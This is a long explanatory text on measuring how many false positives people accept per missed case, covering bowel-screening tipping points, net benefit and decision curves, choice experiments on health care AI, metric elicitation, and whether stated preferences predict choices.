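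The study also included two checks on whether people understood the task. The researchers repeated one question to see whether participants gave the same answer twice. They also included a question in which the enhanced scan had better sensitivity and no loss of specificity, so anyone who preferred the standard scan had probably misunderstood. The analysis covers 72 of the 75 patients because three gave no consistent, logical answers. These checks help detect people who answer at random, but they cannot detect someone who ignores false positives altogether, because a person who always picks the enhanced scan passes both.

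Boone and colleagues kept the non-traders in the analysis and treated their limits as higher than any level offered. Leaving them out would have discarded the 38% of patients who cared most about finding cancer. Their unknown limits are a good reason to report medians, since an average would have required making up a number for each non-trader.

### From a tipping point to a trade-off rate

A drop in specificity is not yet a W, because it doesn't count errors. To convert it, let p be the prevalence, g the gain in sensitivity and d the largest accepted drop in specificity. Sensitivity applies only to people with the disease and specificity only to people without it, so for each person screened the better scan finds g × p extra cases and adds d × (1 − p) false positives. Each extra case found is a miss avoided, which gives:

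W = (d × (1 − p)) / (g × p)

For cancer, the combined median gives (0.45 × 0.998) / (0.10 × 0.002), or about 2,246, which is close to the published 2,250. For polyps, it gives (0.15 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.25), or 4.5, but the paper reports 6.

The difference arises because Boone and colleagues applied the higher false-positive rate to everyone screened. Fifteen per cent of 5,000 people is 750 false positives, or 6 for each of the 125 extra polyps. But only the 3,750 people without polyps can receive a false positive, so the correct count is about 563, or 4.5 per polyp. This makes little difference for cancer, because 99.8% of the people screened do not have it. For polyps it inflates every figure by a third, so the patients' figure of 22 should be 16.5. However, if the polyp questions displayed counts calculated in the same way, participants may have been responding to a ratio of 6, even though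 the percentages on the screen implied 4.5.

Prevalence has a much larger effect on W than this correction does. The combined tipping points for cancer and polyps, 45 and 15 points, differ by a factor of three, but the corresponding values of W differ by a factor of about 500, mostly because cancer is so much rarer. That is appropriate if participants paid attention to the counts. If they looked mainly at the percentages, they might have accepted the same 45-point drop for a disease with a prevalence of 2%, and W would have been about 220. The study can't distinguish these possibilities, because cancer and polyps differ in seriousness as well as prevalence. A researcher could test this by showing half the participants the same disease with a different prevalence and checking whether their W stays roughly the same.

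### Net benefit and the action threshold

With a value for W, an analyst can score any test by its net benefit, which is the number of true positives minus a deduction for false positives, per person:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives / W) / number of people

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares net benefit to the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars, with W as the exchange rate. Net benefit ranks the clinic's three systems in the same order as the cost formula. At W = 30, system A scores the equivalent of 42.7 urgent messages found per 1,000 with no false alarms, B scores 44.5 and C scores 43.1. Net benefit also makes it easy to compare a test with acting on nobody, which always scores zero, and with acting on everybody.

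W also determines how likely a disease must be before acting on it is worthwhile. If W + 1 people have a colonoscopy and exactly one of them has cancer, doctors find one cancer and perform W unnecessary procedures. By the definition of W, the benefit of finding that cancer equals the harm of the unnecessary procedures. The break-even probability, or action threshold, is therefore 1/(1 + W). Vickers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. That doctor has a W of 9 and an action threshold of 10%.

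Decision curve analysis plots net benefit across a range of action thresholds, so readers with different values of W can each find the option that suits them. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) discusses 32 performance measures for medical AI and recommends a few as essential to report, including a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with decision curve analysis.

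The analyst still has to decide which thresholds are plausible, usually without measuring anyone's. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* interprets its AI model's results for thresholds from 5% to 30%. At 5%, a missed cancer is as bad as 19 unnecessary referrals for expert review or further tissue tests, and at 30% it is as bad as 2.3. In bowel screening, the professionals' W of 1,250 corresponds to a threshold of 0.08%, and the patients' W of 4,250 to about 0.02%. The settings differ, but a referral for expert review isn't obviously worse than an unnecessary colonoscopy. A range that stops at 19 referrals per missed cancer may well exclude most patients' preferences.

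An analyst could instead ask decision makers such as physicians for their threshold directly, as *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* proposes. The analyst could also derive the threshold from tipping points like those in the bowel study.

### Colonoscopy for everyone

Applying the measured values of W to the standard scan produces an awkward result. The table compares the scan with a policy of skipping it and giving everyone a colonoscopy, on the assumption that colonoscopy finds every cancer:

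| W | Standard scan | Colonoscopy for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 (professionals) | 0.00166 | 0.00120 |
| 2,250 (combined) | 0.00168 | 0.00156 |
| 4,250 (patients) | 0.00169 | 0.00177 |

At the patients' median, colonoscopy for everyone has a higher net benefit than the standard scan. Colonoscopy finds all 10 cancers in 5,000 people and subjects the other 4,990 to an unnecessary procedure, so its net benefit is 0.002 − 0.998/4,250, or 0.00177. The scan finds 85% of the cancers and has a false-positive rate of 5%, so its net benefit is 0.0017 − 0.0499/4,250, or 0.00169. The difference is equivalent to finding about 0.4 more cancers per 5,000 people.

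*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a simple rule that explains why. A test is better than treating everyone only if the disease rate among the people it clears is below the action threshold. The standard scan clears 4,742 of every 5,000 people, and on average 1.5 of those cleared have cancer, or about 1 in 3,160. Someone with W = 4,250 wants a colonoscopy whenever the risk is above 1 in 4,251, so they would want one even after a clear scan. For someone with W = 2,250, the threshold is 1 in 2,251, so a clear scan is enough for them to go without one.

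Fewer patients might have accepted the trade if the question had described it in terms of perforated bowels. If colonoscopy perforates 1 bowel in 500, then 4,250 extra procedures cause 8.5 perforations for each extra cancer found. But the patients' other answers also suggest that they valued sensitivity highly. When Boone and colleagues asked what people would pay for the extra sensitivity to cancer with no loss of specificity, the median patient chose £201–500 and the median professional £101–200, although the patients had much lower incomes. Preferring the more invasive procedure can also be reasonable. In their prostate example, Vickers and colleagues found that very worried patients would be slightly better off going straight to a biopsy than relying on an imperfect test, and considered this intuitive. Participants may also have felt that a colonoscopy that finds no cancer is still useful,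 since a quarter of people have polyps that it could detect.

The end of the scale is a more serious problem for the figure of 4,250, because the patients' median falls exactly on the last step. Extending the scale would not have helped much. Specificity starts at 95%, so even a scan that flagged every healthy person would only take W to about 4,740, and the design cannot distinguish a patient whose W is 5,000 from one whose W is 50,000. But a scale that ends too early can only hide high values, so it doesn't explain the awkward result. Colonoscopy for everyone beats the standard scan at any W above about 3,160, and a typical patient had accepted more than that well before the last step. At most, offering such extreme steps may have made them seem reasonable.

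The weakest step is probably taking the number literally. The researchers asked participants to choose between two scans but did not ask about skipping the scan, and doing so might have changed some answers. At its worst, the enhanced scan finds 9.5 of the 10 cancers and leads to colonoscopies for 4,491 healthy people. Sending everyone straight for a colonoscopy would find the remaining half a cancer for 499 more procedures, or about 1,000 per cancer. Anyone who really accepts 4,250 per cancer should choose that option, and if most of the patients had refused it, their W would clearly not apply outside the choices they saw. Hogan Lovells report that the FDA, in its guidance, also generally rejects extrapolating preferences beyond the levels included in a study.

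Net benefit also gives every unnecessary colonoscopy the same weight, however many there are. The standard scan leads to about 258 colonoscopies per 5,000 people, so a hospital that offered everybody a colonoscopy would perform 19 times as many. Patients with symptoms would probably wait longer, and some of their cancers would be found later. The participants were thinking about their own odds and had no reason to consider these delays.

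The answers remain good evidence for choosing between scans like the ones in the questions. An analyst could compare two real scans at W = 1,250, 2,250 and 4,250, and if the same one comes out better each time, the disagreement between patients and professionals doesn't affect the choice. When the calculation favours an option that nobody was offered, it would be better to go back and ask people about it. At the clinic, the calculation favours flagging every message over system A for anyone whose W is above 760. But if every message is flagged, the nurses are back to opening them in the order they arrived, including the one about chest pain.

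## Choice experiments and comparisons of whole systems

The tipping-point questions changed only one feature of a scan, but real systems usually differ in several ways. The clinic's patients might care about missed messages, false alarms, and whether an outside company processes what they write. In a discrete choice experiment, researchers describe systems by the same few features, vary all of them, and ask people to choose between systems repeatedly. The pattern across many choices shows how much each feature matters to people. The method is a form of conjoint analysis, which also includes asking people to rate or rank whole products.

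### Building the choice sets

Researchers call the features attributes and the values they can take levels. For the clinic, they could use three attributes: the share of urgent messages missed (2%, 6% or 12%), the share of ordinary messages flagged by mistake (3%, 8% or 20%), and where the messages are processed (at the clinic or by an outside company). A respondent would then see choice sets like this one:

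| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages missed | 2% (1 of 50) | 12% (6 of 50) |
| Ordinary messages flagged by mistake | 20% (190 of 950) | 8% (76 of 950) |
| Where messages are processed | Outside company | At the clinic |

These levels make 18 possible systems and 153 possible pairs, which is too many to ask one person about, so researchers use software to select a subset in which each level appears about equally often and the attributes vary independently. If every system with few misses also kept its messages at the clinic, researchers could not tell which of the two features people liked. Many researchers use a "D-efficient" design, the subset that should give the most precise estimates for a given number of questions.

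Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025) followed these steps in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, with 802 Australians eligible for screening. They chose six attributes after reviewing the literature and consulting an expert panel, and tested a draft in interviews with eight people. They divided 32 choice sets into four blocks of eight, and each respondent answered one block. Everyone also answered two check questions. One had a clearly better option, which 91% chose. The other repeated an earlier choice set, and only 74% gave the same answer twice, so choices in such surveys contain a fair amount of noise.

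Adding attributes makes the task harder. In *From Prompts to Preferences*, which describes software for running these surveys, Brauner (2026) sets a maximum of six attributes because respondents tire quickly with more. Brauner also warns that people faced with a table may look at one or two attributes and ignore the rest. A patient who reads only the row about misses will answer like the non-traders in the bowel-screening study.

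### From choices to part-worths

The usual analysis assumes that each system has a value to the person choosing, and that this value is the sum of the contributions of its levels. These contributions are the part-worths. People don't always choose the system with the higher total, because they make mistakes and care about things that the survey left out. The logit model turns the two totals, V₁ and V₂, into a probability:

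probability of choosing system 1 = exp(V₁) / (exp(V₁) + exp(V₂))

The probability is 50% if the totals are equal, 62% if system 1 is ahead by 0.5, 73% if it is ahead by 1 and 88% if it is ahead by 2. An analyst estimates the part-worths by finding the values that make people's actual choices most probable.

Suppose the clinic's experiment produces a coefficient of −0.10 for each percentage point of misses, −0.02 for each percentage point of false alarms and +0.30 for processing messages at the clinic. System 1 in the table then scores −0.20 − 0.40 = −0.60, and system 2 scores −1.20 − 0.16 + 0.30 = −1.06. The difference is 0.46, so the model predicts that about 61% of people would choose system 1.

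The coefficients have no natural unit. If respondents answered more carelessly, all three coefficients would shrink towards zero and the predictions would move towards 50%. The ratios between the coefficients should stay about the same, so they are more useful. For example, 0.30 divided by 0.10 is 3, so people would accept 3 more percentage points of misses, or 1.5 more missed messages per 1,000, to keep their messages at the clinic.

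The ratio of 0.10 to 0.02 means that people would accept 5 percentage points of false alarms to avoid one point of misses. To turn this into W, the clinic converts the percentages into counts. One point of misses is 1% of 50 urgent messages, or 0.5 messages, while 5 points of false alarms is 5% of 950 ordinary messages, or 47.5. Dividing 47.5 by 0.5 gives W = 95. System A is the best of the clinic's original three for any W above 57, so the clinic should choose it.

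At a clinic with 10 urgent messages per 1,000, the same two coefficients would give a W of 495. As with the bowel scans, the right figure depends on whether respondents thought in terms of percentages or counts, so the clinic should report both figures, as in the table.

### Relative importance depends on the levels

Published studies often report the relative importance of each attribute instead of the coefficients. Analysts calculate it by dividing the attribute's range, which is the difference between its highest and lowest part-worths, by the sum of the ranges of all the attributes. The result depends both on how much people care about each attribute and on how far the researchers let it vary.

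At the clinic, a narrower set of miss rates would reverse the ranking without any change in what people want:

| | Range, misses from 2% to 12% | Importance | Range, misses from 2% to 4% | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 1.00 | 61% | 0.20 | 24% |
| False alarms (3% to 20%) | 0.34 | 21% | 0.34 | 40% |
| Where messages are processed | 0.30 | 18% | 0.30 | 36% |

Misses are the most important attribute in one version of the experiment and the least important in the other, although W is 95 in both.

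The same problem affects a real, fairly typical experiment. In *Patients' Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Applications Versus Clinicians in Disease Diagnosis*, Liu, Tsang and colleagues (2021) asked people in China to choose between two "doctors" or neither. The attributes were who made the diagnosis, the waiting time, the length of the diagnosis, its accuracy, whether it included follow-up, and the price. In an analysis of 428 respondents, accuracy accounted for 39.3% of the total importance and price for 21.7%.

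However, accuracy varied from 60% to 100%, and few hospitals would consider a system that was wrong 40% of the time. Recalculating from the published part-worths with accuracy limited to 80% to 100% lowers its importance to about 25%, slightly behind price at 27%. Accuracy would matter even less to a hospital choosing between systems that were 92% and 94% accurate. The 39% and 25% figures each hold only for a particular set of options. If a developer used importance percentages as benchmark weights, the score would depend partly on which levels the researchers had chosen.

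The part-worths from this experiment also imply that people would give up about 18 percentage points of accuracy to have a clinician confirm an AI diagnosis. This probably overstates how many more wrong diagnoses patients would accept, because they may have assumed that the clinician would correct some of the errors, making the final accuracy higher than the figure on the screen.

### When respondents want different things

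A simple logit model estimates one set of coefficients for everybody and treats all remaining disagreement as noise. In the clinic example, it predicts that 54% of people would choose system A over system B if both processed messages in the same place. The other 46% might share the average preference and have happened to answer differently, or they might consistently prefer B because false alarms bother them more. The clinic needs to know which, because people who consistently prefer B have a real objection to A.

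Analysts can use several models to estimate how preferences differ between people. A mixed logit model lets each coefficient vary across people according to a statistical distribution. A latent class model sorts respondents into a few groups with separate coefficients. Hierarchical Bayes models estimate coefficients for each individual, using other respondents' answers to fill gaps in that person's own.

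In the Australian screening survey, the simple model suggested that respondents, on average, strongly disliked having AI read mammograms alone. Pearce and colleagues then found three classes of respondents. The first (40%) cared mainly about accuracy and had no clear objection to AI working alone. The second (42%) strongly opposed AI, and the third (18%) had concerns about it. The average coefficient therefore overstates the objections of the first class and understates those of the second.

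Pearce and colleagues also used waiting time as the common unit, since Australians don't pay for this screening. They divided each coefficient by the coefficient for one day's wait. On average, women would accept AI in place of one of the two human readers if their results came 10 days sooner. For AI triage, in which AI decides which mammograms specialists examine, the figure was 21 days. No programme could offer that, because results currently take about two weeks. The experiment tested waits of only 2 to 14 days, so the 21-day figure also extrapolates well beyond that range. It suggests that faster results alone would not persuade the average respondent to accept AI triage.

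The groups may also differ in how consistently they answer, which researchers call scale heterogeneity and rarely check for. If one group clicks almost at random, all of its coefficients will be close to zero, and it will look as though its members don't care about any of the attributes.

### What people choose in health care AI

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 27 studies containing 28 choice experiments. The respondents were patients, clinicians and members of the public, and samples ranged from 39 to more than 2,000 people. Of the 163 attributes used across the experiments, 60 concerned usability, such as how a system presents its results or how quickly it responds. This was the most common type, while 45 attributes concerned performance.

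Zhang and colleagues compared people's priorities across 30 combinations of disease and application. Presentation format ranked last in 9 of them, and effectiveness, which covers attributes such as diagnostic accuracy, ranked first in 17. The main exception was decision support, where a usability attribute ranked first in 4 of 7 cases. That seems reasonable, because a doctor who has to use a tool during every appointment will notice its delays.

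Six of the studies had no effectiveness attribute, so effectiveness ranked first in 17 of the roughly 24 cases where it could have. But four of those 17 come from one study that ran the same experiment in four scenarios. The rankings were also based on relative importance, which depends on the range each attribute covers, and Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers sometimes gave accuracy a much wider range than usability. They cite the Chinese experiment, in which accuracy ranged from 60% to 100% and diagnosis time from 0 to 30 minutes. The review is good evidence that large differences in accuracy matter to people, but it doesn't establish that accuracy would still matter most in a choice between two systems that a hospital would actually consider buying.

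Of the 28 experiments, 20 looked for differences in preferences between respondents, but only one looked for differences in how consistently they answered. Many reports also leave out details that readers need to judge the design. Only 14 of the 27 studies described how they randomized the survey.

*The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* used a survey in which participants ranked 13 ways of reading eye scans. The researchers selected these from 54 possible combinations of four attributes: whether the first reader was human or AI, an error rate of 5%, 10% or 20%, a result within one, two or four days, and a second check by a human, by AI or by nobody. Of the 374 people who started the survey, 181 finished. Some of those who commented said the ranking was too difficult, and many of the respondents had impaired sight.

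The error rate accounted for 34.4% of the importance, the second check for 33.6%, speed for 21.1% and the type of first reader for 10.9%. The last figure probably exaggerates how much the first reader mattered, because the researchers appear to have calculated importance for each person and then averaged the results. Importance is based on the range of a person's part-worths, which can't be negative, so people who lean slightly towards AI, people who lean slightly towards humans and people who answer at random all add to the total. If importance is calculated from the group's average part-worths instead, the first reader falls to about 0.5%, while the second check rises to 53% and the error rate to 37%.

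Those averages imply that participants preferred a 20% error rate with a human check to a 5% error rate with no check. They probably took the error rate to describe the first reading and expected the second reader to catch many of the mistakes, since the preference would make little sense if the rate described the final decision. Adding up part-worths works only if each attribute means the same thing whatever the others are. The researchers could have avoided the problem by stating the error rate after any check.

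Neither this study nor the Chinese experiment can produce a W, because each combined misses and false alarms into one figure. The Australian survey described AI as more accurate than a given percentage of radiologists, which is as hard to convert into errors as "safer than 79% of drivers". Radiologists may have clearer views on the two kinds of error. *Radiologist preferences for artificial intelligence-based decision support during screening mammography interpretation* (2022) used choice experiments to study AI tools for detecting breast cancer and predicting its risk. Allegretto reports in *Breast radiologists interested in using AI, but with a catch* that the radiologists wanted detection tools that balanced sensitivity and specificity.

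As with balanced accuracy, giving sensitivity and specificity equal weight can imply a high W. The Australian survey told respondents that screening 10,000 women leads to about 60 cancer diagnoses, and that another 8 or 9 women are diagnosed within the next two years. If about 69 in 10,000 have cancer, a radiologist who values one percentage point of sensitivity as much as one of specificity has a W of about 144.

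### Fairness, privacy and other principles

Researchers have also used forced choices to study values that are harder to count than errors. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested 11 principles that often appear in ethical guidelines for AI, including privacy, transparency and sustainability. They recruited 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia and assigned each one a setting: medical treatment, a bank loan or education. Each person made 11 choices between two AI systems, each described by four of the principles, such as being "designed to be fair in operation".

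Privacy had the largest coefficient (0.23), followed by justice and fairness (0.18) and transparency (0.16). Solidarity was the zero point, and sustainability did not differ significantly from it. Preferences varied by country and setting. The coefficient for privacy was 0.37 in Australia and 0.08 in China. Avoiding harm mattered more in medicine, and fairness ranked first for bank loans.

These effects are small. A coefficient of 0.23 means that about 56% of people would choose a system that offered privacy over an otherwise identical one that offered solidarity. On a standard measure of fit, the model was only 2.7% better than tossing a coin.

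Part of the reason is that people disagreed. In a latent class analysis, 13% of respondents had a very strong preference for privacy and 8% for avoiding harm. Another 32% gave moderate weight to most of the principles. The remaining 47% showed no significant preference except a weak one for responsibility. Carroll and colleagues call this group "ethically disengaged" and suggest that its members may trust institutions to oversee AI. But people who found the descriptions too similar, or who rushed through the survey, would also produce much the same coefficients. The study had an attention check before the experiment, but a repeated choice set, like the one in the Australian survey, would have helped to tell these groups apart.

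Each principle was also either present or absent, so respondents never compared a system with slightly more privacy to one with slightly more accuracy. The results might help a company decide which feature to advertise or build first, but the company can't use them to estimate how many extra errors its users would accept in return for better privacy.

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, came closer to such trade-offs. They gave each of 777 people in the United States one of four scenarios in which software helped to decide on a prison sentence, a mortgage, an insurance premium or a job application. In each question, participants chose from four options along a scale. The scale for fairness and accuracy ran from software that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct to software that favoured nobody but was highly incorrect.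 The two options in between combined a milder bias with milder errors. Similar questions set fairness against privacy and against security, meaning protection from someone who manipulates the system. For privacy, the table uses the risk that an employee could discover whose sensitive data had trained the software.

| Share choosing an option that put fairness first | Prison | Mortgage | Insurance | Hiring |
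|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over accuracy | 20% | 25% | 22% | 32% |
| Over privacy | 63% | 40% | 46% | 76% |
| Over security | 40% | 33% | 45% | 51% |

A clear majority put accuracy ahead of fairness in every scenario. By contrast, the lay people interviewed by Luo and colleagues set very strict limits on unfairness. They gave up nothing by being strict, whereas in this study a fairer system made more mistakes. The comparison is inexact because Bosri and colleagues used hair colour to stand for bias in general, and people might be much less willing to accept software that favoured one race. Some participants also regarded an unfair decision as an inaccurate one, so they may not have seen the two as alternatives.

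Respondents' priorities changed with the setting. They chose fairness over privacy by a wide margin in hiring, but privacy over fairness in mortgages. The options used words such as "slightly" and "moderately", so the answers show which property people preferred but not how much of one they would give up for another. Saying that the software gave the wrong risk for 2% or 10% of applicants would have let the researchers estimate how much accuracy people would sacrifice. After a pilot, Bosri and colleagues also removed the "no preference" option, so the percentages include people who would rather not have chosen.

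### Metric elicitation

Choice experiments usually combine answers from hundreds of people, but if only the two kinds of error matter, a researcher can estimate one person's W from a short series of comparisons. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) calls this metric elicitation. The aim is to discover the scoring rule, or metric, that a person seems to use when comparing classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories.

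The method relies on the action threshold from decision curve analysis. Suppose the clinic's software estimates the probability that each message is urgent and flags those above a cut-off. The best cut-off for a given W is 1/(1 + W), so a nurse with W = 19 should want to flag every message with at least a 5% chance of being urgent. Because each W has a different best cut-off, the one a nurse likes best reveals her W. She sees only the errors each cut-off would produce, so she doesn't have to think about probabilities.

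The search works like this:

1. Start with the full range of cut-offs, from 0% to 100%, and mark the quarter points: 25%, 50% and 75%.
2. Work out the numbers of correct and incorrect decisions at all five cut-offs.
3. Ask the nurse to compare each neighbouring pair, which takes four questions.
4. Keep the half of the range around the cut-off she likes best. If she prefers 25% to both 0% and 50%, for example, the new range is 0% to 50%.
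5. Repeat until the range is narrow enough, and convert its midpoint into W.

Each round takes four questions and halves the range, so five rounds reduce it to about 3 percentage points. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant factor, no method needs fewer questions. Every option also comes from a cut-off that the software could use, whereas in an ordinary choice experiment a nurse may have to judge combinations of errors that no available system could achieve.

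The basic version of the proof assumes that the nurse's scoring rule is a weighted sum of correct decisions on urgent and ordinary messages, so the tenth miss counts as much as the first. (An extension covers some rules that are ratios, such as the F1 score, a common measure that ignores cases correctly left unflagged.) The proof also assumes that her preference has a single peak, meaning that she likes a cut-off less the further it is from her favourite. Finally, the software must estimate probabilities well, because otherwise its cut-offs won't offer the best trade-offs. A nurse with a strict limit of 2 misses would break the first assumption, but the search would still return a W for her.

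### What happens when answers are wrong

People will sometimes give the wrong answer, especially when two options are nearly as good as each other. Hiranandani and colleagues allow for this by assuming that a person may answer wrongly whenever the difference in value between two classifiers is below some amount, e. If the search stops at a range of width ε, the error in the estimated weights is at most:

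√2 × ε + (2/k₀) × √(2 × k₁ × e)

Here k₀ and k₁ describe how closely the cases are packed around the best cut-off. Asking more questions shrinks the first term but not the second, which depends on the person. A person would have to become four times as discerning to halve the second term.

This guarantee doesn't cover someone who misreads a table or clicks the wrong button when the difference is large. Such mistakes matter more here than in an ordinary choice experiment, where hundreds of other answers outweigh a careless one. The search permanently discards half of the remaining range after each round, so a mistake in the first round can eliminate the right answer. Repeating the early questions would help guard against this and take little time.

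Small datasets cause errors too. Hiranandani and colleagues tested the method with simulated people who always answered according to a known rule. It worked on artificial data but was less reliable on two real datasets, one with 569 breast tumour cases and another with 19,020 cases from physics. They express the ratio of a rule's two weights as an angle. The search failed to recover this angle to within about 1 degree in 57% of tests on the larger dataset and 79% on the smaller one. With a tolerance of about 6 degrees, the failures fell to 0% and 7%, although a different setting of the underlying model raised them to 7% and 43%. With few cases, many cut-offs produce identical results, so the search can get stuck at the nearest available option.

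### Testing the method on people

In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) ran what they describe as the first user study of metric elicitation. Ten people aged 25 to 28, all with degrees, compared pairs of systems for diagnosing breast cancer. Diagrams showed how many patients out of 100 each system would diagnose correctly and incorrectly. After the search finished, the participants answered 15 more questions about random pairs, without knowing that these were a test.

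The estimated weights correspond to values of W from about 1.8 to 31, with six of the ten people at 6 or 7. The estimated rules agreed with the participants' later choices 73% to 100% of the time, and more than 85% for nine of the ten. These rates may be high partly because one system is better for almost any W in many random pairs. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline for comparison. A useful one would be how often a fixed W of 6 would have predicted everyone's choices.

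The interviews give a better reason for using comparisons. All ten participants knew that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse. They agreed that comparing two systems was easier than naming a number. They would have liked to see the share of cancers each system found as well as the count, and a description of how each error would affect a patient.

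The study's stopping rule makes high values of W very imprecise. The search ended when the range of cut-offs was about 3 percentage points wide. That covers a small range of W in the middle of the scale but a large one near zero. The two participants with an estimated W of 31 could have had any value from 20 to 63, and the search could not return anything above 63. The typical patient in the bowel-screening study, with a W of 4,250, would have looked like someone with a W of 63. A search that moved through values of W in equal ratios, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, would suit screening much better if the software's estimates were reliable at such low probabilities.

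Metric elicitation also covers less than a choice experiment, because the basic method considers only correct and incorrect decisions. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) extends a version for more than two categories to include factors such as monetary cost and delay. The extended method quickly recovered the right weights, but the tests used synthetic data. A clinic would still need a choice experiment to learn how much patients care where it sends their messages, but its nurses could use metric elicitation, which is faster, to choose a cut-off for the system it buys.

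## Whether stated preferences predict what people choose

Participants' choices between scans in the bowel-screening study were stated preferences, or what people say they want, because nobody had a colonoscopy as a result of their answers. Revealed preferences are what people choose when they have to live with the result. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. Drawing on earlier work in economics and marketing, it notes that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers, whereas circumstances and trade-offs constrain what people do.

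Suppose the nurses' survey answers give a W of 60, so the clinic installs system A. If the nurses then behave as though W were 20, they will resent the false alarms, and the clinic would have done better with system B.

### The dispute over technological risk

Researchers argued about whether stated preferences predict choices long before the question came up for AI systems. In 1969 Chauncey Starr tried to estimate from accident statistics how much risk the American public would accept from a technology. Starr's approach assumed that society had reached, by trial and error, what *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein) calls an "essentially optimum" balance of risks and benefits. It also assumed that accident records show consistent patterns and that the preferences behind them last long enough to guide later decisions.

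Starr concluded that the risk people accept rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so they accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted Starr's data and got different curves. For voluntary activities, accepted risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8, so people would accept only about 3.5 times the risk for twice the benefit. For involuntary activities, it rose with about the sixth power, which implies about 64 times the risk for twice the benefit, but they fitted that curve to three data points. The two curves crossed, so no single multiple could describe the difference between accepted voluntary and involuntary risks.

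Part of the evidence for the cube law came from miners, who earned more where accidents were more common. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as pay for the work itself, the relationship between risk and the remaining pay became roughly linear. Estimates of benefits also depended on the method. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per American per year, but Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gives about $100.

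In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues instead asked people which risks they found acceptable. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated that study almost unchanged with 83 people recruited online. Participants judged whether the current risk of each of 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns, was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be. If they judged it too high, they stated how many times safer the activity or technology would have to be, and if lower than needed, how many times riskier it could be. This method assumes that people can express their tolerance for risk as a number and would stand by that number if they had to give something up for greater safety.

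Almost 40 years after the original study, people ranked the 30 risks in practically the same order, so the answers were not arbitrary. However, the ranking shows which risks seem larger, and the numbers people give for acceptable risk may be less stable.

Slovic and colleagues report that surveys of this kind partly agreed with Starr. People would tolerate higher risks from activities they considered highly beneficial. But their tolerance also depended on familiarity, control and the potential for catastrophe, as well as on whether the risk was voluntary. Respondents also thought the current risks of most activities were too high. If society had already found the best balance between risk and benefit, we wouldn't expect people to want so much more safety, though Starr could have replied that people can ask for a safer car in a questionnaire without having to pay for it.

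### Choices compared with written instructions

More recent studies compare what the same people say and do. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, analysed data from 267 US adults who chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Each person then wrote instructions for an AI model to choose lotteries on their behalf, and later made 13 new choices. The researchers gave the model either the person's first 13 choices or the written instructions, and had it predict the new choices. One randomly drawn decision, made by the participant or the model, determined each person's bonus, which gave participants a reason to choose carefully and write useful instructions.

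| What the model had to go on | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| Written instructions | 71% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

As few as two choices could match the instructions if they came from the harder questions or from a set designed to expose inconsistent attitudes to risk. Two easy choices did not, presumably because nearly everybody answers an easy question the same way. A clinic would likewise learn little from asking nurses to compare system A with a program that never flags anything.

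People seem to have had trouble putting their preferences into words. When the model wrote a description of each person's preferences from their 13 choices and predicted the new choices from that description alone, it got 73% right. Its descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' instructions. Participants also couldn't tell which method suited them. Among those for whom one method was more accurate, 56% picked that method to act for them, which is not significantly better than chance.

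Choices had only a 3 percentage point advantage over instructions, and instructions worked better for 28% of participants. The design also favours choices, because the test consisted of more choices of the same type. In addition, lotteries are very different from missed cancers. Still, the result supports asking nurses to compare a few closely matched systems before asking them to write a policy on acceptable errors.

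### Priorities compared with ratings

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated how important it was for an AI model to be factual, creative, safe and so on. They then held about six conversations each. In each conversation, up to four models answered the participant's opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers from 21 models.

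To compare priorities with scores, Chen and colleagues first used features of the text to measure how factual or creative each answer was. For factuality, for example, they counted numbers and capitalized words. On average, people who gave an attribute a priority one standard deviation higher rewarded its text feature by only 0.09 points more, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers replaced the text features with other participants' opinions of the model that had written the answer, the estimate was 0.93 points, clearly above zero.

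Taken alone, the first result would suggest that people don't know what they want, and the second would suggest the opposite. The second measure is probably closer to what participants meant by "factual", since a count of capital letters is a poor test of truth. But even an effect of 0.93 points is small, given that scores for a single message typically spanned 52 points.

The survey hadn't asked about length, yet an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, the largest effect of any feature. Participants also saw longer answers as more factual and informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, but their relative priorities among the seven attributes did not predict this weight.

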